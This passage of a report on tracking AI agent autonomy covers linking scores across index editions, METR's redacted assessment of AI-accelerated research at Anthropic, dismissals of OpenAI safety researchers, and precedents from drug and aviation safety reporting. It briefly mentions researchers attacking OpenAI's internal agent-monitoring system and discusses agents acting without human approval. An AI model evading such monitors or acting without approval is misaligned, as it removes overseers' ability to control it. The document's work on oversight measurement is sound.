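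An organization that hosts an index can have its own interests even if it takes no money from industry. One indicator in the AI Safety Index records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. A company that disagrees with that policy may get a lower grade even if it tests its products carefully. An index of agents should therefore record what a product lets users do and leave out whether its maker supports particular rules about agents.

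### Joining editions whose rules changed

Researchers sometimes have good reasons to change their scoring rules, and they can often continue the trend if they score the same products under the old and new rules at the same time. Statisticians do something similar, called linking or splicing, with price indexes when the typical basket of goods changes.

Suppose a set of products averages 50 under the old rules and 40 under the new ones. Dividing 40 by 50 gives a factor of 0.8. The next year, the researchers use only the new rules and get an average of 44. Dividing 44 by 0.8 gives 55 on the old scale, a 10% rise from 50.

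The overlap must involve the same products on the same date. Dividing the FMTI's 2025 average by its 2024 average gives 0.70, but using that as a conversion factor would assume that no company had changed its conduct and attribute the whole drop to the new rules. Researchers have to plan an overlap before they collect the evidence, because it is hard to create one afterwards. The FMTI team could rescore the 2024 reports under the new rules, but those reports do not answer most of the 55 new questions, so companies would lose points for questions nobody had asked them.

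Even a proper overlap does not guarantee a good factor. The calculation assumes that the new rules lower every product's score in roughly the same proportion. Two products can have the right averages and still break that assumption:

| | Old rules | New rules | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 80 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Product B | 20 | 40 | 2 |
| Average | 50 | 40 | 0.8 |

If product A improves to 48, the new average rises to 44. Converting each score with that product's own factor gives 96 and 20 on the old scale, an average of 58. If product B improves to 48 instead, the new average is again 44, but the old-scale scores are 80 and 24, an average of 52. The single factor gives 55 in both cases. Researchers should therefore publish the overlap scores for every product, so that readers can see whether the factors are similar.

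The factor can also produce impossible results near the top of the scale, where a new score of 85 would convert to 106 out of 100. Small errors in the factor matter too. If its true value could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.84, a new score of 44 could mean anything from 52 to 58 on the old scale. These errors compound each time researchers link another edition, so a team that changes its rules every year will eventually have a long series that is too imprecise to show much.

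Linking fails completely when the new rules measure something else. Suppose the old rules gave points for publishing safety documents and the new ones give points for asking users before risky actions. The same products might average 50 under the old rules and 40 under the new ones. If more products then started asking for approval and the new average rose to 44, linking would convert that to a rise from 50 to 55 in the score for published documents, even if no company had published any more of them. In that case the researchers should end the old series and start another.

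### A minimum design

An index of agents could keep a trend going with a small set of fixed commitments:

- A fixed core of perhaps ten fields, including the default approval setting, the maximum autonomy level, and whether the agent can start work with nobody present.
- A rotating remainder for new subjects, such as payments one year and long-term memory the next, which the researchers leave out of the trend.
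- Archived evidence for every entry, with the date and the reason for the score.
- An overlap year, in which the researchers apply both old and new rules whenever they change a core field.
- A named host that agrees to maintain the data and hand everything over if it withdraws.

A core of ten fields keeps the work manageable. Covering 30 products takes 300 entries, compared with 1,350 in the second edition of the AI Agent Index. A team that lost half its funding could skip the other fields for a year and still add that year to the trend data.

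The FMTI would have benefited most from a larger core of unchanged indicators and an overlap year. It already had a host and published its evidence, but it kept only nine indicators the same. If the researchers had kept 30, they could have added 70 on new subjects and still published an average for those 30, with each indicator worth about three points instead of 11.

The AI Safety Index nearly meets the requirement for a fixed core, but its weights have changed, so the design also needs a fixed way to combine the fields. Where experts have to use judgement, the institute could have them regrade some of the previous edition's evidence sheets without seeing the old grades. Lower grades the second time would mean the panel had become stricter.

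A named host might have kept AI Lab Watch running after its author moved on, although an organisation would still have had to pay someone to do the work. RDR's history suggests that an orderly handover matters more than keeping the same host. RDR continued after its founder left and after it had left two host institutions, because other people could take over its methods and do the research. They included a network of researchers at universities and civil society groups in several countries.

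The AI Index reprints other people's figures, so it would need more than a fixed core. Its editors would also need to copy the warnings about breaks in each series and show the change among the same nine companies beside the FMTI's headline average.

Researchers can't make companies answer their questions, however they design the index, so its core should consist of facts that researchers can establish without the companies' help, if necessary by trying the product. They could then extend the trend even if every company ignored them, though some business products require a paid contract.

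## METR's assessment with Anthropic's internal data

Outsiders can try a product without its developer's help, but they can study how the developer's staff work with unreleased models only if the company shares its records. Anthropic gave this access to METR, the nonprofit that developed the time-horizon tests, between August and October 2026, and METR published its assessment on 5 November. METR chose the methods and drew the conclusions, while Anthropic decided what METR could see and how much of the evidence the public could read.

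### What METR set out to measure

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI research and development at Anthropic. If models help build their successors, a company could advance much faster than its public releases suggest. METR also reviewed what Anthropic had written about this in its August risk report, the company's own account of the dangers its models pose.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the assessment for eleven weeks and interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times. The internal data included training metrics, the computing power used in each area of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential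 RSI in 2027* (2026).

Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR therefore could not have caught a wrong benchmark score by rerunning the test.

The assessment measured the pace of research at one company rather than autonomy across AI products. A laboratory could double its pace while people still review every change its agents make, or let agents run whole experiments unsupervised and get no faster because experiments still have to wait for computing power. Anthropic's staff described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training, but METR's main estimate does not show how much of the work people still checked.

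### How METR reached "about twice as fast"

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. It dated unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees could use them. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

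The recent trend is about 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reader's reworking of METR's chart. The earlier rate must then have been about 15. A one-time jump could produce the same figures as a lasting change of pace. If a single new model added 14 points at once while the underlying rate stayed at 15 points a year, the year's total would also be 29, but the next year's would fall back to 15.

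Anthropic's unreleased models show what happened after the jump that came with its Mythos models. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the jump was a one-time step, but that the internal models make this hard to defend. When dprkay fitted a jump and a change of slope together, the slope after Mythos was 1.63 times the earlier one, a smaller acceleration than METR's 1.9.

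The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The baseline is also uncertain, because Anthropic may have had a slow period before late 2025. If its normal rate was 18 points a year, 29 points would be only 1.6 times as fast.

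Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this could be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The restriction to well-specified tasks matters because benchmarks measure performance on work with a clear goal and a gradable answer better than they measure the ability to choose which experiment is worth running.

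METR was less sure about the cause. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training computing power, but one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR's subjective guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. If the rate had doubled and the causes add up, Anthropic would have been improving its models at 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

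### What METR found in the August risk report

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarises the public version of the August report, in which Anthropic stated that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged into its products. Anthropic also reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two.

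The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 using one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), by Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed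 it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

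In May, METR (2026) also found problems in the earlier, February edition of the report, which rested partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since. METR published its original review alongside an updated one, so readers could see what it had objected to before Anthropic revised the text. A tracker of autonomy should keep a similar record whenever a company corrects its figures.

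### What the redactions hide

The agreement for the November assessment let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

Readers can check the benchmark argument fairly well. They can see METR's ranges, draw other trend lines through the published scores, as dprkay did, and decide whether a jump explains the scores better. But they cannot test the unreleased models, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from accelerating further. They also cannot judge how far the hidden evidence should have moved METR from the benchmark figure. METR acknowledged that readers have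 to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

METR reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it. Another competent team might have reached different conclusions from the same records, so a summary by METR can't fully replace access to them.

Anthropic said it removed confidential details because they might help its competitors speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. This reasoning is plausible, because details of how a company doubled its pace would be valuable to rivals, and anyone worried about the speed of AI development should not want them to spread. But Anthropic would also have a commercial reason to hide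 evidence that made it look bad, and outsiders cannot tell which redactions were necessary.

Cotra had made the case for openness in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argued that published evidence lets companies learn from each other's safety work, brings in scientists who do not profit from faster development, and shows which evaluators are competent. Anthropic's objection applies directly to her first argument, since a rival can learn about speed as well as safety from the same document. Her third argument is harder to answer, because the public cannot distinguish a demanding evaluator from a friendly one if evaluators publish only their verdicts.

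Without publishing the full report, Anthropic could let another evaluator, or a government official with a duty of confidentiality, read it and state whether the evidence supports the conclusions and whether each redaction was needed. Mowshowitz prefers a subpoena from Congress.

Redactions need not be this heavy in every study. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic also removed or edited only a few of the results in the pilot that let outside researchers study Claude conversations. Statistics on how people supervise agents are more like that usage data than like training secrets, so they would probably be redacted less than the evidence on research speed was.

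### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI says that an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

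The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information was involved and what the policies allowed. A company needs rules on confidential information, even for staff who work with evaluators. But an OpenAI employee who reads both accounts may reasonably decide to tell METR as little as possible, whichever is true. An evaluator would then hear mostly what the company had approved, and might not notice what was missing.

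METR still published results from its work with OpenAI after the dismissals. In a study released on 22 October, a METR employee and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. They may have done much of that work before the dismissals, so its publication does not show whether staff became more guarded.

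### Terms that would turn an assessment into a tracker

An agreement like METR's could support regular measurement of autonomy, but it would need firmer terms. METR had some of those terms in its work with Anthropic.

| Term | What METR had |
|---|---|
| Fixed metrics | No agreed set, though it could recalculate the benchmark trend |
| Repeated visits | Several reviews, with different questions and levels of access |
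| Control over publication | Control of its conclusions, but not of the evidence |
| Independent funding | Yes, apart from free use of Anthropic's models |
| Protection for staff | Interviews, but little public sign of protection for those interviewed |

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures that come close to fixed metrics: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents on Anthropic's systems, and how the company divides its computing power. The company published a first snapshot and plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures. The oversight measure would be directly relevant to exercised autonomy inside the company, but not to the agents its customers use. A contract could add monthly figures from Claude Code, such as the share of sessions in which nobody approved an action or interrupted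 the agent. It should also fix the definitions and require Anthropic to supply the data, because a company that is free to decline requests could stop reporting when the numbers become embarrassing.

Repeated reviews need the same terms each time to show a trend. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, but their terms differed, so they do not form a series. One of the last two, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), drew on the internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but made no redactions. The review that followed two weeks later drew on eleven weeks of access to much more data.

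Regular visits look manageable for METR. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is 27.5 person-weeks, so four such visits a year to each of five developers would take 550, or roughly 11 people working all year. A visit to collect a few fixed figures should take much less time. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it would still need the other four developers to agree.

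On 15 October, Anthropic announced a more continuous arrangement. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises a METR team access like that of employees. Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026) reports that the six researchers may publish their findings freely, except for sensitive information. A tracker's contract should list in advance the figures that the company cannot redact. Otherwise the company could classify an unwelcome rise in unsupervised work as sensitive. METR's right to disclose that its findings depend on redacted evidence is also worth copying.

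METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the assessment. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that this is not enough. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also considers METR too small for the job and argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

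After Gyges wrote in September, METR published findings that contradicted the impression left by Anthropic's August report. Those findings are good evidence that METR will publish unwelcome conclusions, but they do not address his point about authority. Anthropic can still end the access, and only a law could change that, such as the American bills that would place government evaluators inside companies. Anthropic's criteria require that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. The new arrangement is slightly at odds with the requirement of operational independence, since Anthropic supplies the METR team with hardware and office space, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

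Working on the company's equipment reduces the risk that attackers steal the company's data from an evaluator. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others tried to reach METR's internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses. Customers' session logs are more sensitive than benchmark scores, so an evaluator tracking autonomy should examine them inside the company and take away only totals.

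Staff would need protection as well as permission to give interviews. The contract could list the subjects employees may discuss with the evaluator, provide a channel for doing so, and bar the company from punishing anyone who uses it in good faith. The evaluator would accept matching duties of confidentiality. METR already sorts information into six levels and, for the most sensitive work, limits knowledge of an unreleased model to the researchers involved, who refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026). With such rules in writing, a dispute like the one at OpenAI would depend on whether the researchers had used the agreed channel, which an arbitrator could check without making the information public.

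## Drug safety monitoring as a precedent

METR studied one developer's records in depth. Drug regulators have to monitor many companies' products for decades. They collect reports from anyone who suspects a medicine has harmed someone, and they also ask many organisations to run the same calculation on their own health records and return the totals. The second method is the more useful model for tracking autonomy.

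### How a report reaches the regulator

Clinical trials are too small and short to reveal every side effect. After the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a medicine, serious problems can emerge once millions of people use it, as the FDA's *The Public’s Stake in Adverse Event Reporting* explains. About 4% of new drugs eventually leave the market because of serious harms that trials missed, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026).

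If a patient develops a severe rash a week after starting a new tablet, she or her doctor can report it to the FDA or the manufacturer, but neither has to. A manufacturer that receives a report must pass it on to the FDA. For medical devices, hospitals and other health facilities must also report deaths and serious injuries.

The FDA used to collect reports of adverse drug events in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). In March 2026 it began replacing FAERS and several other databases with one system, AEMS, which publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. The FDA says the old databases together received about 6 million reports a year, on products ranging from vaccines to animal food. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) points out that the change did not affect companies' duty to report.

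Britain's Yellow Card scheme works in much the same way. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs the scheme, which dates from 1964 and receives about 60,000 reports in an average year, according to Cave in *The value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated*. Anyone can report, and the government notice *Suspect an adverse reaction?* says that a suspicion is enough. Manufacturers must report, but health professionals have no legal duty to. The MHRA looked at countries that require them to report and found little evidence that this helps to detect problems, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. RCGP's *Yellow Card Scheme* notes that the scheme already accepts reports about AI in medical devices.

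These systems work best for rare and unexpected harms. Within four months of approving the antibiotic Zyvox in 2000, the FDA received four reports of a serious bone marrow condition, which were enough to prompt a new warning on the label.

### The proportional reporting ratio

Regulators can't find every pattern by reading millions of reports, so they also use statistics to look for signals, meaning products and problems that are reported together unusually often. A simple measure is the proportional reporting ratio, which is the share of a product's reports that concern one problem, divided by the same share for all other products.

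Suppose a regulator collected reports about AI agents, and 30 of the 200 reports on one agent concerned actions that the user had not approved. For all other agents combined, 100 of 4,000 reports concerned such actions. The shares are 0.15 and 0.025, so the ratio is 6.

A ratio of 6 is a good reason to investigate, but it does not mean that the agent is six times as likely to act without approval. The 30 reports could come from 10,000 sessions or from 10 million. A news story about the agent may have prompted users to complain, and some may have forgotten that they switched on auto-approve. The FDA warns that its database contains duplicates, unverified information and events that the product may not have caused. The ratio is also erratic when there are few reports. If the agent had only five reports and one was about an unapproved action, the ratio would be 8.

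The ratio is even less suitable for measuring a trend:

| What changes | This agent | All other agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 of 200 | 100 of 4,000 | 6 |
| The company fixes a billing fault, which removes 100 other complaints | 30 of 100 | 100 of 4,000 | 12 |
| Reports of unapproved actions double for every agent | 60 of 230 | 200 of 4,100 | 5.3 |

Fixing the billing fault doubles the ratio, even though the agent takes no more unapproved actions than before. When reports of unapproved actions double across the whole market, the ratio falls slightly, because it compares each product with the others. A tracker of autonomy needs to detect such a market-wide rise. *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, from the Association of Immunization Managers, quotes the FDA's disclaimer that the reports alone cannot establish how often events occur, whether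 the rate has changed, or how products compare.

### Missing reports and rofecoxib

Most side effects never reach a regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a systematic review of 37 studies from 12 countries, compared the reactions researchers found through intensive searches with those that had been reported. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. In studies of specific drugs and serious reactions to them, the median was still 85%.

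Changes in under-reporting can create a false trend. If 94% of reactions go unreported, 1,000 reactions produce 60 reports. If a publicity campaign then lowers that share to 88%, the same number of reactions produces 120 reports, and harm appears to have doubled.

The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, shows how late the reports can arrive. More than 80 million people took it between 1999 and September 2004, when its manufacturer withdrew it because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) worked out when the World Health Organization's database of reports could have revealed the risk of heart attacks. Their measure, a more conservative variant of the proportional reporting ratio, crossed their threshold only in the last quarter of 2004, after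 the withdrawal. Of the 2,422 heart attacks in the database, 93% happened before the withdrawal but were reported after it.

Health records from four European countries showed a strong association between the drug and heart attacks by the third quarter of 2000. Doctors record a heart attack whether or not they suspect a drug, but someone files a side-effect report only if they suspect one. Few would suspect a drug when the patient is older and has arthritis, because such a patient might well have had a heart attack anyway.

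The comparison probably makes the health records look better than they should. Patadia and colleagues acknowledge that their method did not correct for other differences between people who took the drug and people who didn't, and that getting access to the records could have delayed detection by up to a year. They also searched the reports for a few narrow terms, such as "acute myocardial infarction", and may have missed cases coded under simpler terms. But Moslemzadeh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from British family doctors' records. They compared the three months before each patient's heart attack, stroke or heart failure with earlier periods for the same patient, and found that this method would have detected the risk within two years of the drug's launch.

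Even good data may not be enough. By June 2000, a trial had found more heart attacks among rofecoxib users than among users of the comparison drug, but the difference was at first attributed to a protective effect of the comparison drug.

### How Sentinel works

After the Vioxx controversy, Congress ordered the FDA in 2007 to build a system that could search data on 100 million people by July 2012. It provided no money and did not require insurers or hospitals to share their data. Abbott, in *The Sentinel Initiative as a Knowledge Commons*, describes how the FDA persuaded them to take part voluntarily. The resulting system, Sentinel, exceeded the target and could eventually search data on more than 178 million people. The Sentinel Initiative now lists 13 data partners that keep records in its common format, most of them insurers and health systems. A typical query has four steps:

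1. The FDA chooses a question and a study design.
2. An operations centre at the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute sends the same program to each relevant partner.
3. Each partner runs the program on its own records, behind its own firewall.
4. The partners return their results, and the centre combines them for the FDA.

The results usually contain only totals. The Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies* lets partners send information about individuals, without names or other direct identifiers, when a question requires it. Abbott says that in rare cases the FDA may need to see a patient's actual records, for example to confirm that a side effect occurred.

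A recent case shows how Sentinel complements reports. In July 2023 the FDA began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour among people taking GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. It pooled 91 clinical trials and used Sentinel to study 2.2 million people with type 2 diabetes at ten data partners. The Sentinel Initiative's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists & Intentional Self-Harm* gives the rate of self-harm as 1.13 cases per 1,000 person-years on GLP-1 drugs and 1.22 on one of the alternatives, a difference that could be due to chance. In January 2026 the FDA (2026) asked manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour from three weight-loss products. The reports were a good reason to investigate, but they could not establish whether the drugs raised the risk, because they did not show how many people took the drugs or how often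 similar patients harmed themselves.

Sentinel can also produce wrong answers. After many reports of bleeding among people taking the blood thinner dabigatran, a Sentinel analysis found no more bleeding than with the older drug warfarin. A later FDA study of Medicare patients found more bleeding in the stomach and intestines with dabigatran. Abbott suggests that the patients in the two studies differed in age and that Sentinel could not fully adjust for other differences. Totals from an AI developer would need similar care because new and experienced users supervise agents differently.

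### A shared query for AI agents

Suppose a government institute wanted to know the share of coding sessions in March 2027 in which an agent changed a file or sent a message without approval. Developers would first have to agree on what counts as approval. For example, a developer might have 1,000 such sessions, with a person approving the actions in 300, an automatic classifier checking them in 600, and nothing checking them in the other 100. The unapproved share would be 10% if the classifier's check counts as approval and 70% if only a person's approval counts.

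Each developer would then copy the relevant records into a common table with one row per action. The columns could give the session, date, product version, permission setting, type of action and who approved it. The same program could run on every developer's table, so differences in the results would not come from differences in programming. Developers would have to leave the approval column blank when approval takes place inside a customer's own software, so the program should count approved, unapproved and unknown actions separately. The Sentinel Initiative publishes its standard programs with version numbers, and doing the same here would let anyone see when the calculation had changed.

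Small counts can expose individual customers. OpenSAFELY, a British health-data platform, tells researchers in *Applying statistical disclosure control* to remove averages and similar summaries that describe seven or fewer patients. DARWIN EU, a European network for studying health records, generally hides counts below five.

A hidden count can often be worked out from the published ones. If a developer reports 500 unapproved sessions in total, with 420 in software and 76 in finance, and hides the health care figure, anyone can subtract to find that it is 4. DARWIN EU's software can therefore hide linked results too. For agents, the minimum should apply to customers as well as sessions, as it does in Anthropic's usage studies.

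Such minimums also hide new kinds of use at first, and splitting the count among developers makes this worse. If ten developers each have between one and four sessions of a new kind, and each reports only "fewer than five", the total could be anywhere from 10 to 40. The operations centre could instead receive the exact counts in confidence and apply the minimum to the total.

Sentinel's operations centre routinely checks the data that partners have converted, according to *A Query Workflow Design to Perform Automatable Distributed Regression Analysis*. Such audits would matter more for AI than they do in medicine, because an AI developer would be reporting on its own product, whereas an insurer has little reason to hide the side effects of a drug that another company makes. An auditor could run 1,000 test sessions through ordinary customer accounts, leave 300 of them unsupervised, and check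 that the developer's program counts those 300 correctly. The auditor would also need to inspect how the developer converts real logs, in case it treats the test accounts differently.

Companies that use agents may be the closest equivalents of insurers, since they have less reason to make any one developer's product look good. But they have an incentive to appear to supervise agents carefully, so audits would still be necessary.

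Sentinel's history suggests that voluntary participation can work, though on limited terms. The FDA covers partners' costs and has restricted the system to safety questions, partly because partners feared that comparisons of their data could make them look bad. The FDA usually receives results without the partners' names. Richard Platt of Harvard Pilgrim, who led the project, called it "15 percent technical and 85 percent governance". AI developers might accept a combined figure more readily than a ranking of companies, but the combined figure would not show which company's product had changed.

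The arrangement has also lasted. Harvard Pilgrim ran the pilot under a five-year contract worth $120 million, then won another five-year contract for up to $150 million. The FDA paid for Sentinel out of general funds instead of asking Congress for dedicated money, which gave the team time to build it without pressure for quick results. An AI version would also need time before it produced results, since its first few years would mostly be spent agreeing on definitions.

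### Proposals to copy drug monitoring

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue for a government version in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*. Stein later produced the count of agents' tools for the UK AI Security Institute. In 2023, he and Dunlop drew lessons for AI from the FDA in *Safe before sale*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation.

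Their main proposal is to connect data on which industries and products use a model, how people use those products, and what harm results. They note that the FDA already links doctors' observations of individual patients to data on whole populations. For agents, such links would supply the total number of sessions, which the reporting ratio lacks. A regulator could then tell whether 30 complaints came from 10,000 sessions, a rate of 0.3%, or from 10 million, a rate of 0.0003%.

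They advise governments to start with incidents, first collecting cases from public sources and later perhaps requiring companies to report major ones, as the EU and California now do in some circumstances. They also advise governments to request specific figures from companies, hire people who can analyse them, and support technical measures such as agent identifiers and activity logs.

For collecting the figures, they point to Britain's Office for National Statistics, which receives aggregated data from payment companies and can legally require businesses to answer surveys. A statistics office seems better suited to maintaining a long data series than a body that tests dangerous capabilities, because it already repeats the same questions for years and keeps individual companies' answers confidential.

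They suggest figures such as the number of users, use by industry and region, and the degree of tool use, which they describe as a way to assess AI's potential to operate autonomously. Tool use is a poor guide to supervision, so a request today should also include counts of approvals and interruptions. They also warn that mandatory misuse reporting could give companies a reason to detect less misuse. Similarly, a company that had to report unsupervised sessions might stop recording whether anyone approved an action, which is another reason to publish the "unknown" count.

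Stein and colleagues recognise that voluntary cooperation gives a biased picture of the market, and that governments would struggle to collect data on open-weight models running on private machines. They recommend techniques that protect privacy but do not set out a shared query like Sentinel's.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A drug stays the same for years. Doctors have prescribed warfarin since 1954, so a study of patients from one decade can inform treatment in the next. AI products can change within months. Anthropic released three versions of its Fable model between June and November 2026, and it can change a product's approval settings without releasing a new model. The FDA's investigation of GLP-1 drugs took two and a half years. If an investigation of an agent took that long, few people would still be using the version studied by the time it ended.

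Recording the version and settings with each report would help, but it would also split the reports into smaller groups. Thirty complaints spread evenly over three versions leave ten for each. Smaller groups are a greater problem for finding rare harms than for measuring supervision, because a popular agent can produce enough sessions in a day to estimate how many ran without approval.

Agents also have no equivalent of a prescription record, which shows who received which drug, when and often at what dose. Moslemzadeh and colleagues needed those dates to compare patients' periods on and off rofecoxib. A developer's logs come closest, but they miss people who run models at home, and the records of anyone who uses several companies' agents are split among those companies. An insurer can often link a prescription to a later hospital stay. A developer may see its agent pay an invoice but not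 the dispute with the supplier a month later, and the supplier may not know that an agent was involved. A shared query could therefore measure supervision fairly well but harm poorly.

The most basic difference is that autonomy is not an adverse event. Someone who leaves an agent working overnight and finds a good result in the morning has nothing to report. If a product stops asking for approval by default, its users may no longer regard unapproved actions as faults, so complaints could fall even as those actions become more common.

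Studies of how doctors use a drug are a closer equivalent in medicine. Abbott reports that Sentinel helped the FDA understand how doctors used prasugrel, a heart drug that they should not give to anyone who has had a stroke. Researchers can count how often patients with a past stroke receive it, whether or not it harms them. A query about agents could similarly count every payment that an agent sent without approval, including the large majority that caused no trouble.

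## Confidential aviation reporting and pooled flight data as precedents

In American aviation, crews submit confidential reports of mistakes and near misses on flights that end safely, and airlines pool the data that their aircraft record on ordinary flights. The reports can explain why something nearly went wrong, but only the flight data can be used to measure how often that happens.

### Why NASA receives the reports

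On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

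The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted to collect such accounts from the whole industry. But the FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, and it recognised that this would discourage people from confiding in it, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but cannot punish pilots, to receive the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, with the FAA paying for it and NASA running it.

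### From cockpit to newsletter

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes an incident he reported to NASA. While flying in California, he flew through the corner of restricted airspace, without further incident. The controller had told him to remain clear of it, but another radio call blocked part of the message and he thought he had permission to enter.

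At NASA, a safety analyst reads each report and removes anything that could identify the people involved, but keeps the details of the incident. NASA also returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, a step that FAA guidance treats as central to keeping reporters anonymous. If a report reveals a fixable hazard, NASA alerts the organisation responsible. It sent 36 alerts in February 2026, 13 of them about airports or their procedures. Selected reports go into a public database, and NASA's monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*, prints excerpts. According to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, NASA does not verify the reports, so they describe what the reporter believes happened.

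NASA's confidential reporting system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received 8,846, more than half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots. NASA says earlier reports had considerable influence on the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars airline crews from non-essential tasks and conversation during critical parts of a flight, but acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents the system has prevented.

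### Limited protection from penalties

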